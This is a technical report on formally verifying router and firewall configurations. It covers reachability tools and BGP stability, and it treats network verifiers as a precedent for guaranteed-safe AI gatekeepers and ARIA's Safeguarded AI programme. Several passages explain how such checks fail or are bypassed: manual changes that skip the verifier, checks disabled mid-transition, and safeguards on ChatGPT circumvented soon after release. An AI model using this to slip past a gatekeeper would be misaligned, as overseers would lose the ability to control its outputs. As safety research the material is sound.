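# Formal verification of telecommunications and computer network configurations

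## Networks, configurations and the idea of a checked guarantee

Formal verification of network configurations uses mathematical methods to prove that a network will deliver, block or route traffic as its operator intends. A configuration is the text or data that tells a router, switch, firewall or radio how to behave. Large operators run thousands of these devices, and their configurations jointly determine how the network behaves, so a line that looks harmless on one device can stop traffic several devices away. In verification, a trusted program checks a proposed change before it reaches the live network. A similar arrangement is central to a proposal for making AI systems safe, so network verification may be a precedent for it.

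### How a packet crosses a network

Take a company with three sites and one router at each: R1 at the head office, R2 at the data centre and R3 at a distant branch. The head office uses the addresses 10.1.0.0/16, the data centre 10.2.0.0/16 and the branch 10.3.0.0/16. An address is a string of 32 bits, and "/16" means that the first 16 are fixed and the other 16 can vary, so each site has 65,536 addresses.

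When a machine at the head office contacts one at the branch, it cuts its data into packets and puts a header on each. The header holds the source and destination addresses, a protocol number, and port numbers that identify the applications at either end. R1 compares the destination with its forwarding table, takes the most specific entry that matches, and passes the packet to the router named there:

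| Destination | R1 sends the packet to |
|---|---|
| 10.1.0.0/16 | the local office network |
| 10.2.0.0/16 | R2 |
| 10.3.0.0/16 | R2 |
| anything else | the internet provider |

R2 does the same with its own table, and R3 delivers the packet. The forwarding tables and any filters along the path make up the data plane, which determines what currently happens to each packet.

The control plane fills in the tables. Inside the company it runs OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), a protocol in which every router sends the others a list of its links and their costs, then computes the lowest-cost path to every destination. If the links R1–R2 and R2–R3 cost 10 each and a slow direct link from R1 to R3 costs 50, traffic from the head office to the branch goes through R2, at a total cost of 20. Between R1 and the internet provider the company runs BGP (Border Gateway Protocol), which separate networks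 use to announce to each other the destinations they can reach. BGP has no shared measure of cost. Each network ranks the routes it receives by its own policy, and may prefer a longer route because it comes through a cheaper supplier. The tables therefore depend on both the configuration and the environment, meaning which links are up and which routes outside networks announce.

Now for the wrong line. The branch keeps its door controllers on 10.3.9.0/24, a block of 256 addresses, and the operator wants no machine at the other sites or on the internet to reach them. An engineer adds an access control list (ACL), an ordered list of rules that permit or drop packets, to R2's link towards R3. In simplified notation it should read:

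```
deny   any -> 10.3.9.0/24
permit any -> any
```

The router goes down the list and applies the first rule that matches. If the engineer types /16 for /24, the first rule covers every address at the branch, and R2 drops everything on its way there. Packets from the branch still get out, but the replies never come back, so the site is cut off. The slow direct line is no help. OSPF reacts to links that fail, and no link has failed; R1's table still points to R2. (If the link between R2 and R3 did break, OSPF would move the traffic to the slow line, which has no filter, and the branch would come back to life.)

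### Verification, testing, simulation and monitoring

A verifier takes a configuration, a model of how the devices behave, and a specification, which is the operator's intent in a form that a machine can check. Its result is either a proof that the specification holds in every case the model covers, or a counterexample: a concrete packet, failure or announcement that violates it. Write *c* for the configuration, *e* for an environment, and *F(c, e)* for the data plane that the control plane computes from them. To verify *c* against a specification φ is to establish that

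for every environment *e* in *E* and every header *h* in *H*, φ(*F(c, e)*, *h*) holds,

where *H* is the set of all headers and *E* the set of environments that the operator wants covered. Some tools take one data plane as given and cover only the headers. Others cover the environments too, at a much higher price in computation.

Testing tries particular packets in whatever environment exists at the time. An engineer who sends a test packet from the head office to the branch will notice the /16 error at once. An engineer who logs into R2 and tests from there may miss it, because on many routers an outgoing filter does not apply to packets that the router itself creates. If the error had been /20 instead, R2 would have dropped traffic to 4,096 addresses, but a test packet to 10.3.40.1 would still have gone through. Testing every combination of the five header fields named above is impractical,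 because they total 104 bits and so have about 2 × 10³¹ possible values. At a billion tests a second, this would take some 600 trillion years.

Simulation computes *F(c, e)* from a model for one chosen environment. It can run before the change goes live, but it leaves the other environments unexamined. Monitoring observes the real network, so it needs no model of the routers, but it finds the fault only after the branch has lost its connection. Verification, unlike monitoring, depends on a model, so its proof about *F* may not hold for the real network if *F* is inaccurate.

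Proving the exhaustive claim is practical because a verifier need not check the cases one by one. Verifiers rely largely on two tools to avoid this. One is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula over numbers and bits, or proves that there are none. Given the formula "*h* is bound for the branch, lies outside 10.3.9.0/24, and matches the deny rule", it would return an address such as 10.3.0.1 for the faulty list and a proof that no such header exists for the correct list.

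A binary decision diagram (BDD) is a graph that represents a set of bit strings, often compactly. Each node tests one bit. The branch's 65,536 addresses need only 16 nodes, because the other bits don't affect whether an address is in the set. Programs can intersect, join and compare whole sets by operating on their graphs, though for some sets the graph becomes unmanageably large.

### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

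This procedure does not depend on who wrote the configuration. That is also the central idea of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of designs, called guaranteed safe AI, in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which establishes that the system, or its output, meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time grows. Under the paper's definition, the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where it cannot be exact, include too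 many possibilities rather than too few. The specification should encode the risks that a society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.

In this scheme, a verifier must approve any output from the AI before it can affect the world, and the AI itself may remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues justify this by arguing that finding a program together with a proof that it complies may be very hard, but checking the proof can take only a few hundred lines of human-written code, which are all that people need to understand.

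The example of the three routers illustrates their objection to relying on tests. Testers can miss a serious failure that is present throughout testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Even a good record is less reliable when conditions change. A self-driving car's million safe miles are weaker evidence about the next million if other drivers become more aggressive around it.

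For networks, the world model consists of *F* and the set *E*, which together describe how routers forward and filter packets, how the protocols compute routes, and which failures and announcements may occur. A safety specification might require that the head office can reach every branch address outside 10.3.9.0/24 whichever single link fails. The verifier is a program that searches for a packet header and an environment that violate the specification. Whatever proposed the change, whether an engineer, a script or a language model, takes the place of the AI. Because no model predicts people well, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list a set of possible human behaviours, without probabilities, and that the specification hold for each of them. Network verifiers can treat neighbouring networks in the same way, by requiring a property to hold whatever routes the neighbours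 announce.

The framework also grades each component by how much safety it would give, with world models rated from 0 to 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. A network verifier that proves its property for all cases would reach level 9, where the proven probability of failure can be zero relative to the model. Its specifications would more plausibly be at level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Network verification is thus a precedent for strong proofs of limited properties, but it offers much less guidance on how to specify "no harm".

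### ARIA's programme and its changes of plan

Dalrymple, the framework's first author, also set up a public programme around the idea, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body, backed with £59 million. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed building a "gatekeeper". Advanced AI models would help experts write the world model, search for proofs and train a controller able to satisfy them, while a formally verified proof checker would examine the resulting certificates. Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The candidates were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials, and beamforming and subchannel allocation in 5G mobile networks. Beamforming uses many small antennas to steer radio energy towards a particular handset, and a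 subchannel is a slice of the available frequencies.

ARIA's August 2024 call for applications, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), again included telecommunications. It listed three tasks: allocating beamforming subchannels in real time to save transmitter energy, managing backhaul capacity (the links that join radio masts to the rest of the network), and planning long-term expansion. Networks fit ARIA's selection criteria fairly well. It wanted problems where the science is settled, the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts, AI is not used because it is unreliable, and existing controllers provide a baseline.

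All three tasks, however, are optimisation problems in which the AI runs or plans part of a physical system. Checking a router configuration is closer to verifying software. In the same call, ARIA described software verification as highly suitable for a "simplified gatekeeper workflow" but left it out, reasoning that the AI community already believed it was possible and valuable. This report therefore covers a kind of verification that ARIA did not think it needed to demonstrate.

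The call offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for pilot work. Two to four teams were then to share a second phase, for which the document gives both £8.4 million and £8.2 million. ARIA dropped that phase separately from its reorganisation of November 2025. In the reorganisation, according to ARIA's interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency stopped the selection of a team for the machine-learning part of the programme. General AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple had expected, and he thought they would soon supply by default much of what the team was to develop. He also named a new leading candidate for a demonstration, a formally verified firewall to protect connections that power grids and water systems now run over the open internet.

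In 2026, ARIA decided not to go ahead with its planned second call for cyber-physical applications. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the pilot projects will run to their scheduled end, and the agency is considering extensions for a few of them. The focus moved to cybersecurity. In the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the new programme director, Nora Ammann, redirects £18 million from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She gives a technical reason and a political one, which is that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely. Her appendix of example domains still includes telecommunications network optimisation. The programme is due to end in late 2027. On the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked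 proofs, which a separate team will then attack.

ARIA also funded work on radio access networks, which belongs with the rules for radio spectrum. But pilot work can no longer progress to a full telecommunications demonstration as planned, so evidence on whether a gatekeeper works in networks has to come mainly from people who built verifiers for their own purposes.

### The argument from precedent

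How far that evidence applies to AI depends on an argument that can be stated as four premises, though Dalrymple and colleagues do not state it in this form.

Premise 1: The model matches the network in every respect that affects the specification.

Premise 2: The operator can state its intent in a form that a machine can check.

Premise 3: The check is feasible at the size of a real network, and more trustworthy than whoever or whatever proposed the change.

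Premise 4: Every change passes through the check.

Conclusion: The operator can accept changes from a proposer it does not trust, as far as the stated intent goes.

If network engineers have made all four premises true, the builders of guaranteed-safe AI have a working example. But success with routers would be weak evidence that the approach can work for a hospital or an economy, because routers are machines that run published protocols. If a premise keeps failing even for routers, that is stronger evidence that it will fail in the harder cases.

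Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how mismatches between model and world weaken a proof. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proven over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each configuration change counts as a step and ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% over a thousand changes.

Stating the intent is harder than it looks, even for the three routers. Suppose the operator had specified only that no outside machine may reach the door controllers. The faulty list satisfies that requirement because it blocks the door controllers along with everything else at the branch, so a sound verifier would have approved the list despite the outage it causes.

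Network verifiers differ from the framework's tiny proof checker in a way that the premise about trust leaves out. An SMT solver does the searching itself, and it is a large program that can have bugs. Some solvers can also write a certificate for a smaller program to check, and Ammann includes such certificates in the kinds of evidence her programme should support. Without a certificate, the operator is trusting both the solver and the code that translates configurations into formulas.

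Ensuring that every change passes through the check is as much an organisational problem as a mathematical one. During an outage, an engineer with the right password can log into R2 and type the line by hand, bypassing the verifier.

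## Reachability: which packets can get from one point to another

A single data plane is the easiest thing to verify because the environment is fixed, the routers have already filled in their forwarding tables, and only the packet header varies. An operator's requirements then become statements about sets of headers.

Let *R(a, b)* be the set of headers with which a packet can travel from point *a* to point *b*, and let *T* be the traffic that a requirement concerns. Most checks are for one of these properties:

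| Property | Statement about headers |
|---|---|
| Reachability | every header in *T* is in *R(a, b)* |
| Isolation | no header in *T* is in *R(a, b)* |
| No loops | no header takes a packet back to a port it has already passed through |
| No black holes | no header takes a packet to a device that has no rule for it |
| Waypoint | *R(a, b)* becomes empty if the model leaves out device *w*, so all traffic from *a* to *b* goes through *w* |

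The mistyped ACL in the three-router example leaves *R*(head office, branch) empty. This violates reachability, although the door controllers are isolated, as the operator wanted.

### Header space analysis

*Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown, 2012) proposed a way to compute these sets without knowledge of particular protocols. It treats a header of *L* bits as a point in the space {0,1}^L and ignores what the bits mean. A wildcard expression describes a block of these points, with an x wherever a bit may be 0 or 1. For example, 10xxxxxx covers the 64 eight-bit headers that begin with 10. Any set of headers is a union of wildcard expressions.

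Each switch, router or firewall has a transfer function, which takes a header *h* arriving on port *p* and returns whatever comes out:

T(*h*, *p*) = {(*h*₁, *p*₁), (*h*₂, *p*₂), ...}

An empty result means the device drops the packet. The function Ψ combines the transfer functions of all the devices, and a topology function Γ carries a packet from one end of a link to the other. One hop is therefore Φ = Ψ(Γ(·)), and *k* hops are Φ applied *k* times. To find which packets can get from *a* to *b*, the program starts at *a* with an expression of all x's, which stands for every possible header. It passes this expression through the functions along each path to *b* and takes the union of the results.

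Suppose that switch A forwards 10xxxxxx to switch B, and that B drops 1011xxxx and passes everything else to *b*. Of the 256 possible headers, 64 get from A to B. The program must then subtract 1011xxxx, which it does by intersecting with the complement. A header lies outside 1011xxxx if it differs in at least one of the four fixed bits, so the complement is

0xxxxxxx ∪ x1xxxxxx ∪ xx0xxxxx ∪ xxx0xxxx.

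Neither 0xxxxxxx nor x1xxxxxx has anything in common with 10xxxxxx. The other two expressions give

10xxxxxx − 1011xxxx = 100xxxxx ∪ 10x0xxxx.

Each of these covers 32 headers, and they share the 16 headers in 1000xxxx, so 48 of the 256 headers can reach *b*.

If a device rewrites headers, the headers that arrive differ from those that *a* sent. Suppose B also overwrites the first two bits with 11, so that *b* receives 110xxxxx ∪ 11x0xxxx. The inverse of a transfer function maps each output back to the inputs that could have produced it. Since B receives only headers beginning with 10, the inverse recovers the original headers, 100xxxxx ∪ 10x0xxxx. This gives the operator the complete set of headers, whereas a solver typically returns one counterexample at a time.

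Subtraction can greatly increase the computation the method needs. If B has two more rules, which drop 10xx11xx and 10xxxx11, the two expressions become four and then eight, because a header avoids each rule when either of the rule's last two fixed bits is 0. Only 27 headers are left, but no union of fewer than eight expressions describes them. With *k* such rules, each on its own pair of bits, the number of expressions is 2^k.

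Hassel, Kazemian and colleagues' software, postpones the problem by storing a set as one union minus another and expanding it only at the end. Without this, their tests ran more than 400 times slower. They also assume that each expression matches only a few rules at each device, because the rules in the core of a network tend to be broad. The running time of a reachability check then grows roughly as *dR*², where *d* is the largest number of hops and *R* the largest number of rules in a router. This assumption is based on ordinary networks, and a network with unusual filters could violate it. Checking reachability is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad (2017) point out in *Delta-net* that it becomes tractable when switches match only blocks of destination addresses.

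To find loops, Hassel injects the all-x expression at every port and follows it until some of it returns to that port. A returning packet won't necessarily circulate forever, because its header may have changed. Hassel therefore compares the returning headers with the original headers that produced them. If the two sets are disjoint, the loop ends. If the returning set is contained in the original set, the loop is infinite. Otherwise, Hassel repeats the comparison on the headers the two sets share.

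Kazemian and colleagues tried Hassel on Stanford University's backbone, which had 16 routers, 10 switches, more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 ACL rules. On a laptop, searching for loops from 30 ports took 560 seconds. Building the model took another 151 seconds, so the paper's figure of under ten minutes covers only the search. Checking reachability between the student dormitory and computer science department routers took 13 seconds. The check confirmed the restrictions described in an administrator's comments in the configuration.

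The search found infinite loops for packets to ten addresses. The loops arose between virtual local networks, which share the same switches but behave as separate networks. Each had a protocol that prevents loops within it, but nothing prevented a packet from crossing into another virtual network and back. The problem had stayed hidden because the switches had learned where individual machines were, so a test packet sent that day might well have got through. Kazemian and colleagues deliberately left these learned locations out of the model because they expire.

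They also simulated a typing error much like the one at the branch. A rule meant to discard traffic to unused addresses in a /14 block covered only a /16, so packets to the remaining unused addresses bounced between Stanford and its internet provider. Hassel found the loop, and its output led back to the faulty line.

### Checking every change as it happens

Thirteen seconds is good enough for a company that changes its configurations once or twice a day, but in a large data centre, software may rewrite forwarding rules thousands of times a second as customers' virtual machines move. Many of these networks use software-defined networking, in which a central controller writes the rules for all the switches. A verifier placed between the controller and the switches can check each rule before it takes effect.

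*Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) describes such a verifier, called NetPlumber. It keeps the intermediate results of header space analysis in a dependency graph whose nodes are rules. An edge runs from one rule to another if a link joins their devices and some header leaving the first rule matches the second. In the eight-bit example with the single drop rule, A's rule has edges to both of B's rules, and NetPlumber subtracts 1011xxxx from what B's "pass" rule receives. If the operator deletes the drop rule, NetPlumber returns those 16 headers to the "pass" rule and follows them onward without recomputing anything else.

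Checking a typical rule change against one policy took 50–500 microseconds on Google's wide-area network, the Stanford backbone and the US research network Internet2. Changes that affect many paths took much longer. Adding a link, for example, took 1.5–4.8 seconds on average, depending on the network.

The Google test also shows a problem with checking every step. Kazemian and colleagues had two snapshots taken six weeks apart, but not the order of the changes between them. Every data centre stayed connected when they applied all the additions first, but NetPlumber reported lost connections when they started with the deletions, although the network ended up in the same state. A verifier that blocks every violation may therefore block a legitimate sequence of changes partway through. Their remedy is to switch off the affected checks during the transition, which leaves the network unprotected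 until it is complete.

*VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013), presented at the same conference, groups packets into equivalence classes. Each device forwards all the packets in a class in the same way, so checking one of them is enough. When a new rule arrives, VeriFlow finds the existing rules that overlap with it and divides the affected headers into classes. If the new rule covers 11.0.0.0/8 and an old one covers 11.1.0.0/16, the three classes are the addresses below the smaller block, inside it and above it. VeriFlow then draws a forwarding graph for each class and searches it for loops and dead ends.

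In a simulation of 172 routers with recorded BGP updates, each check took 0.38 milliseconds on average, and 94.5% of the changes affected only one class. Link failures again took longer to check, at 1.15 seconds on average, because most affected more than 1,000 classes.

VeriFlow comes close to the gatekeeper that Dalrymple proposed for AI. It can block a faulty rule without the operator having to trust or inspect the controller's code, which may come from another organisation. It cannot prevent physical failures such as a broken cable. Khurshid and colleagues suggest that when a change affects very many classes, the network may have to install the rules first and finish the check afterwards.

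VeriFlow's graphs for different classes are often nearly identical. Delta-net, by Horn and colleagues, avoids some of this duplication by keeping a single graph and labeling its edges with the packets that use them. It treats addresses as numbers, so every block of addresses is an interval, and the ends of all the intervals divide the number line into pieces called atoms. If one rule forwards addresses 0 to 15 and a higher-priority rule drops 10 and 11, the atoms are 0–9, 10–11 and 12–15, and the outgoing edge carries the labels for 0–9 and 12–15. A new rule creates at most two new atoms, and Delta-net then only has to move labels between the edges of the switch that changed. This took about 40 microseconds on average, less than a tenth of VeriFlow's time in the same experiments.

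### Rules that match several fields

Intervals suit ordinary forwarding because it depends only on the destination address. An ACL rule may match five fields at once, so its classes are five-dimensional boxes, and a cut along one dimension can split boxes that differ in all the others. The number of classes can grow exponentially with the number of such rules.

AP Verifier, by Yang and Lam, avoids many of these cuts by starting from the behaviour of the devices. For each port, it computes a predicate, which is a logical formula for all the packets that the port lets through. It then splits the header space into the smallest number of classes from which it can build every predicate. These classes are called atomic predicates. In the example of A and B with one drop rule, there are three:

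1. the 192 headers that do not begin with 10;
2. the 16 headers in 1011xxxx;
3. the remaining 48 headers.

A forwards classes {2, 3} and B passes {1, 3}. AP Verifier compares these short lists of numbers and finds their intersection, {3}, which is the same 48 headers as before. However, a rule change can force it to compute the classes again.

*APKeep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the number of classes at its minimum while the rules change. It divides each device into separate functions for forwarding, filtering and rewriting. When a rule arrives, it computes which headers will now get different treatment. A new "deny" rule for traffic that the ACL already denies changes nothing, so APKeep creates no class for it. Otherwise it splits off only the affected headers, and it merges any classes that now get the same treatment.

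The difference is large on the Stanford data. With 686 ACL rules included, a version of Delta-net that Zhang and colleagues had extended to several fields created more than 15 million classes, while APKeep needed 515. They also measured the average time to check one rule change, with and without the ACLs:

| Tool | Forwarding rules only | With ACL rules |
|---|---|---|
| NetPlumber | 8,700 microseconds | 9,532 microseconds |
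| VeriFlow | 468 microseconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Delta-net, extended | 9 microseconds | out of memory |
| AP Verifier | 1,953 microseconds | 2,072 microseconds |
| APKeep | 94 microseconds | 127 microseconds |

APKeep's own designers ran these tests of rival tools, and they concede that there may be better ways to extend Delta-net. They also had to make up the order of the changes. NetPlumber looks much slower here than in its own paper, partly because they injected traffic at every device, whereas the 50–500 microseconds are for a single policy. Still, the table shows why speed on plain forwarding is a poor guide to speed on a network with filters. Delta-net is ten times faster than APKeep on plain forwarding but fails to finish when there are filters.

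AP Verifier and APKeep both store their classes as BDDs. The 27 headers that needed eight wildcard expressions also need eight BDD nodes, one for each bit. Each further rule on a new pair of bits adds only two nodes, but would double the number of wildcard expressions. The BDD grows this slowly only if it tests the two bits of each pair close together, and with a bad bit order it grows exponentially too.

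These tools now usually use BDDs. Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023) report that BDDs proved highly versatile in Batfish, which analyses configurations as well as forwarding. In *ddNF*, Bjørner, Juniwal and colleagues (2016) got better results with a different data structure, though it is exponentially worse in the worst case.

However, a BDD does not treat a field as a unit, and this wastes memory. Suppose that three sets of packets have the same condition on the source address but different conditions on the destination. If the diagram tests the source first, it needs three copies of the source condition, because each copy must lead to a different destination condition. *NDD* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds an outer diagram, the network decision diagram, in which each node stands for a whole field and each edge carries a small BDD for the values of that field. The three sets can then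 share one BDD for the source condition. In a small example, this reduces the number of BDD nodes from 50 to 24 but adds a few outer nodes.

Li and colleagues put their library into five existing verifiers, including APKeep and Batfish, and report that memory use and running time both fell by a factor of about 100. The reduction depends on each rule matching only a few fields, as on Purdue University's campus network, where only 25 of 392 ACLs matched more than one field. Where rules match most of the fields, the new diagram may be no better than a BDD.

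### Spreading the work over several machines

A central verifier can still fall behind. Guo, Chen and colleagues report in *Flash* that existing techniques could not handle "update storms", when a large network produces very many changes in a short time. One remedy is to divide the headers among several machines. Kazemian and colleagues did this for NetPlumber by giving each machine a different group of destination addresses. With five machines, the average time to check that all of Google's data centres could reach each other fell from 5.74 to 1.39 milliseconds, but adding more machines hardly reduced it further. They simulated the machines by running them one after another on a single computer, so these times exclude any time spent communicating between machines.

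Network devices can also do part of the verification themselves. A 2023 patent, *Methods and systems for distributed network verification*, describes a scheme in which each device builds a BDD of its own behaviour and a central service applies the BDDs in turn along the path from source to destination. The patent also covers a fully distributed version. Another approach, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a system called RCDC, breaks a network-wide requirement into local contracts for individual devices. It relies on the regular layout of a data centre, so it would be hard to apply to an irregular network.

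When devices describe their own forwarding, the central verifier doesn't have to model each one, but the operator has to trust the devices' descriptions instead of the verifier's models. The check may miss a bug in a router's software that affects both its forwarding and its description of that forwarding.

### Address translation, firewalls and load balancing

Transfer functions model everything a device may do with a packet as depending only on the packet's header and arrival port. Three common kinds of device fit this model poorly.

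Address translators rewrite addresses so that many machines can share a few public ones. Header space analysis handles fixed rewriting rules, as in the example where B overwrites two bits. These rules complicate equivalence classes, because if a later device treats two rewritten headers differently, the verifier must also separate the original headers that led to them. VeriFlow's prototype did not support rewriting. APKeep does, and it checked most changes in under a millisecond with up to 20 translators in the network.

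Many translators, however, choose a port number for each new connection as it starts. Kazemian and colleagues suggest replacing the unknown port with x's, so that the model includes every possible choice. If no packet can get through in the model, none can get through the real translator either. But a path in the model may use a port number that the translator would never assign, so the verifier can raise false alarms about isolation and can wrongly report that one point is reachable from another.

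A stateful firewall is harder to model. It lets a packet in from the internet only if a machine inside has already opened the connection, so it can treat two packets with identical headers differently. T(*h*, *p*) does not record the earlier packet. Kazemian and colleagues acknowledge that NetPlumber cannot model such devices, and say that the definition of a flow would have to include more than headers and ports. If an operator models all replies as permitted, the verifier will report that outsiders can reach the inside, while modeling them all as blocked makes every ordinary web connection appear to fail. Zhang and colleagues name two tools, SymNet and VMN, that focus on this kind of device.

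Load balancers spread connections over several paths or servers, usually by a calculation on the header that looks random from outside. The transfer function can return all the possible outputs, but *R(a, b)* then contains every header that might arrive. Suppose a balancer uses two paths and a faulty filter blocks one. Every header can still reach *b* by the other path, so the reachability check succeeds while about half of the connections fail. To catch this, the verifier must also check that no possible path drops the traffic. The same notation describes multicast, where a device sends a copy to every output, so whoever writes the specification has to know which of the two behaviours the set represents.

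### What a snapshot leaves out

All these methods examine forwarding rules that already exist or that a controller is about to install. Khurshid and colleagues stress the advantage of working from what the routers actually computed. If a bug in the routing software has produced a wrong table, the verifier checks that table, whereas analysing only the configuration could miss the error.

A reachability result applies only to the forwarding tables the verifier checked. When routers compute their own tables, the verifier has to collect copies, and Kazemian and colleagues warn that periodic checks find only the problems that last longer than the interval between snapshots. Copies taken while the network is changing can also mix old and new rules, showing a state the network was never in. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking a violation as suspicious and checking again after a set time before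 raising an alarm.

A reachability result from one snapshot, even a perfect one, may not hold for the next. Suppose the engineer has corrected the ACL on R2 so that it blocks only traffic to the door controllers. A verifier correctly proves that no machine at the head office can reach them. Then the link between R2 and R3 breaks, OSPF moves the traffic to the unfiltered direct line, and every machine at the head office can reach the door controllers.

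Delta-net and APKeep can quickly list the packets that use a particular link. APKeep took 1.37 milliseconds on average to do this and check for loops in a network with 1.12 million rules. But neither tool computes where OSPF will send those packets if the link fails, so finding out in advance which points the failure would expose requires a model of the control plane.

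## Stable routing: what a configuration will lead to

To predict where traffic will go after a link fails, a verifier has to compute *F(c, e)*, the data plane that configuration *c* produces in environment *e*. Under OSPF, *F(c, e)* has one value because all routers add up the same link costs. BGP has no shared costs, so *F(c, e)* has several possible values for some configurations and none for others.

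### Stable states

The usual definition comes from Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*. They treat a network as a graph in which every node is trying to reach one destination, the origin, which has the number 0. Each node *v* has a set *P(v)* of permitted paths to the origin and ranks them in order of preference. A path assignment π gives each node one of its permitted paths, or no path at all. A node can only extend a path that a neighbour is using, so its choices are

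choices(π, *v*) = {*v* followed by π(*u*), for each neighbour *u* of *v*} ∩ *P(v)*.

The assignment is stable if every node has the path it ranks highest among those available, given its neighbours' choices. No router would then change its route. This equilibrium need not be the best outcome for the network as a whole.

Griffin and colleagues' simplest network with two stable states, which they call DISAGREE, has two nodes besides the origin. Each would rather go through the other than go direct:

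| Node | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 2 | 2 → 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 |

If node 1 uses its direct route, node 2 gets its first choice, the route through node 1. Node 1 can't then go through node 2, because node 2 would send the traffic straight back, so neither node has a better route to switch to. The reverse, in which node 2 uses its direct route, is also stable. Which outcome the network reaches depends on whose announcement arrives first.

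With three nodes in a ring, there may be no stable state:

| Node | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| 2 | 2 → 3 → 0 | 2 → 0 |
| 3 | 3 → 1 → 0 | 3 → 0 |

Suppose node 1 goes direct. Node 3 then takes its first choice, 3 → 1 → 0. This leaves node 2 with only its direct path, since 2 → 3 → 1 → 0 is not on its list. But once node 2 goes direct, node 1 switches to 1 → 2 → 0, which it prefers. Now suppose node 1 is using 1 → 2 → 0. Node 2 must be going direct, so node 3 can't be, or node 2 would go through it. Node 3 must therefore be using 3 → 1 → 0, which requires node 1 to go direct. Both cases end in a contradiction, so the routers keep changing their routes as long as these policies are in force. Each policy is reasonable by itself, and the fault appears only when they are combined. BAD GADGET, the slightly larger example in the paper, fails in a similar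 way.

Both of these networks contain a dispute wheel, a ring of nodes in which each node ranks a path through the next node at least as high as its own path to the origin. Griffin and colleagues prove that a network without a dispute wheel has exactly one stable state, that an abstract version of BGP always reaches it, and that both results still hold after any set of links fails.

The theorem also explains why ranking paths by cost is safe. In a dispute wheel, let *Qᵢ* be the path from node *i* of the ring to the origin, and *Rᵢ* the stretch from node *i* to the next node. If the nodes rank paths by cost, each must have

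cost(*Rᵢ*) + cost(*Qᵢ₊₁*) ≤ cost(*Qᵢ*).

Adding these inequalities around the ring cancels all the *Q* terms, which leaves the total cost of the ring at zero or less. This is impossible if every link has a positive cost.

A network with a dispute wheel may still work. BAD BACKUP, another of the paper's examples, has a single stable state until one link fails, and then it has none. Operators can't check the whole internet for dispute wheels, because networks seldom publish their full policies. Even if every policy were known, deciding whether a stable state exists is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes a copy of DISAGREE, whose two stable states stand for true and false, and each clause becomes a copy of BAD GADGET that can settle only if the clause is true.

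### Simulating one environment at a time

Early configuration checkers did not compute routes. One of them, rcc, translates configurations into a common format and can find known kinds of mistake before a change goes live, such as OSPF configured at only one end of a link, or two routers with the same identifier. But Fogel, Fung and colleagues point out in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* that such tools leave much of the configuration unanalysed, so operators find it hard to tell whether an error will affect any traffic.

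Batfish computes the data plane that a configuration would produce in a chosen environment, then analyses it in much the same way as a verifier analyses a snapshot. One example in the Batfish paper is simplified from a large university network. Router n2 is attached to a private block of addresses, 10.0.0.0/24. To keep some parts of the network away from this block, the operator has configured router n3 to discard and log any packets for it. But n3 also announces its manually configured routes to the other routers through OSPF. Router n1 therefore learns two routes to the block with the same cost and splits its traffic between them, so the packets sent through n2 arrive and n3 discards the rest.

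Batfish finds the error in four stages. It parses the configuration files and turns each relevant line into a logical fact, such as the OSPF cost of a particular interface. It then simulates the routing protocols by applying rules to these facts, and to facts about the environment, until no new routes appear. Next, a solver searches the resulting data plane for packets that break a property. In this case it finds a packet from n1 that one path delivers and another drops. Finally, Batfish runs this packet through the simulated network and lists the routes it matched, which leads the operator to the discard rule on n3. Without such a tool the error can go unnoticed for a long time, because a user whose connection fails will probably get through on a second attempt.

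The same network has an error that one simulation can't reveal. A customer with two blocks of addresses connects to both n1 and n2, but the filter on n2 accepts only one of the blocks. While all the links are up, traffic for the other block goes through n1 and nothing seems wrong. Batfish detects the problem only by computing another data plane, in which the customer's connection to n1 has failed.

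Fogel and colleagues checked properties that the operator does not have to specify, such as whether every path from a router treats the same packets alike. They found many violations in two university networks, and the operators confirmed that most were errors.

The original Batfish modelled the protocols in Datalog, a language in which the programmer states logical rules and leaves the order of execution to an engine. Brown and colleagues explain that they gave up Datalog when they turned the research prototype into a product because some features of real configurations, such as arithmetic and pattern matching in routing policies, were very awkward to express as rules. Datalog was also slow, partly because they could not control the order of execution. BGP's choice of route depends on the OSPF paths, so it makes sense to finish OSPF first, but the engine might compute BGP routes from provisional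 OSPF paths and then have to redo them. It also kept every intermediate result in memory, including routes that the routers had already rejected.

The third difficulty was DISAGREE, which occurs in real networks. Operators often configure two border routers to prefer routes through each other, so that traffic stays inside the network for as long as possible. Suppose both receive the same route from outside at once. In a simulation where all routers act in step, each announces its outside route, switches to the other's, and withdraws its own announcement. Each then loses the route it has just adopted, because the other has withdrawn it, and the cycle repeats. Real routers are unlikely to stay in step, but the simulation would never finish.

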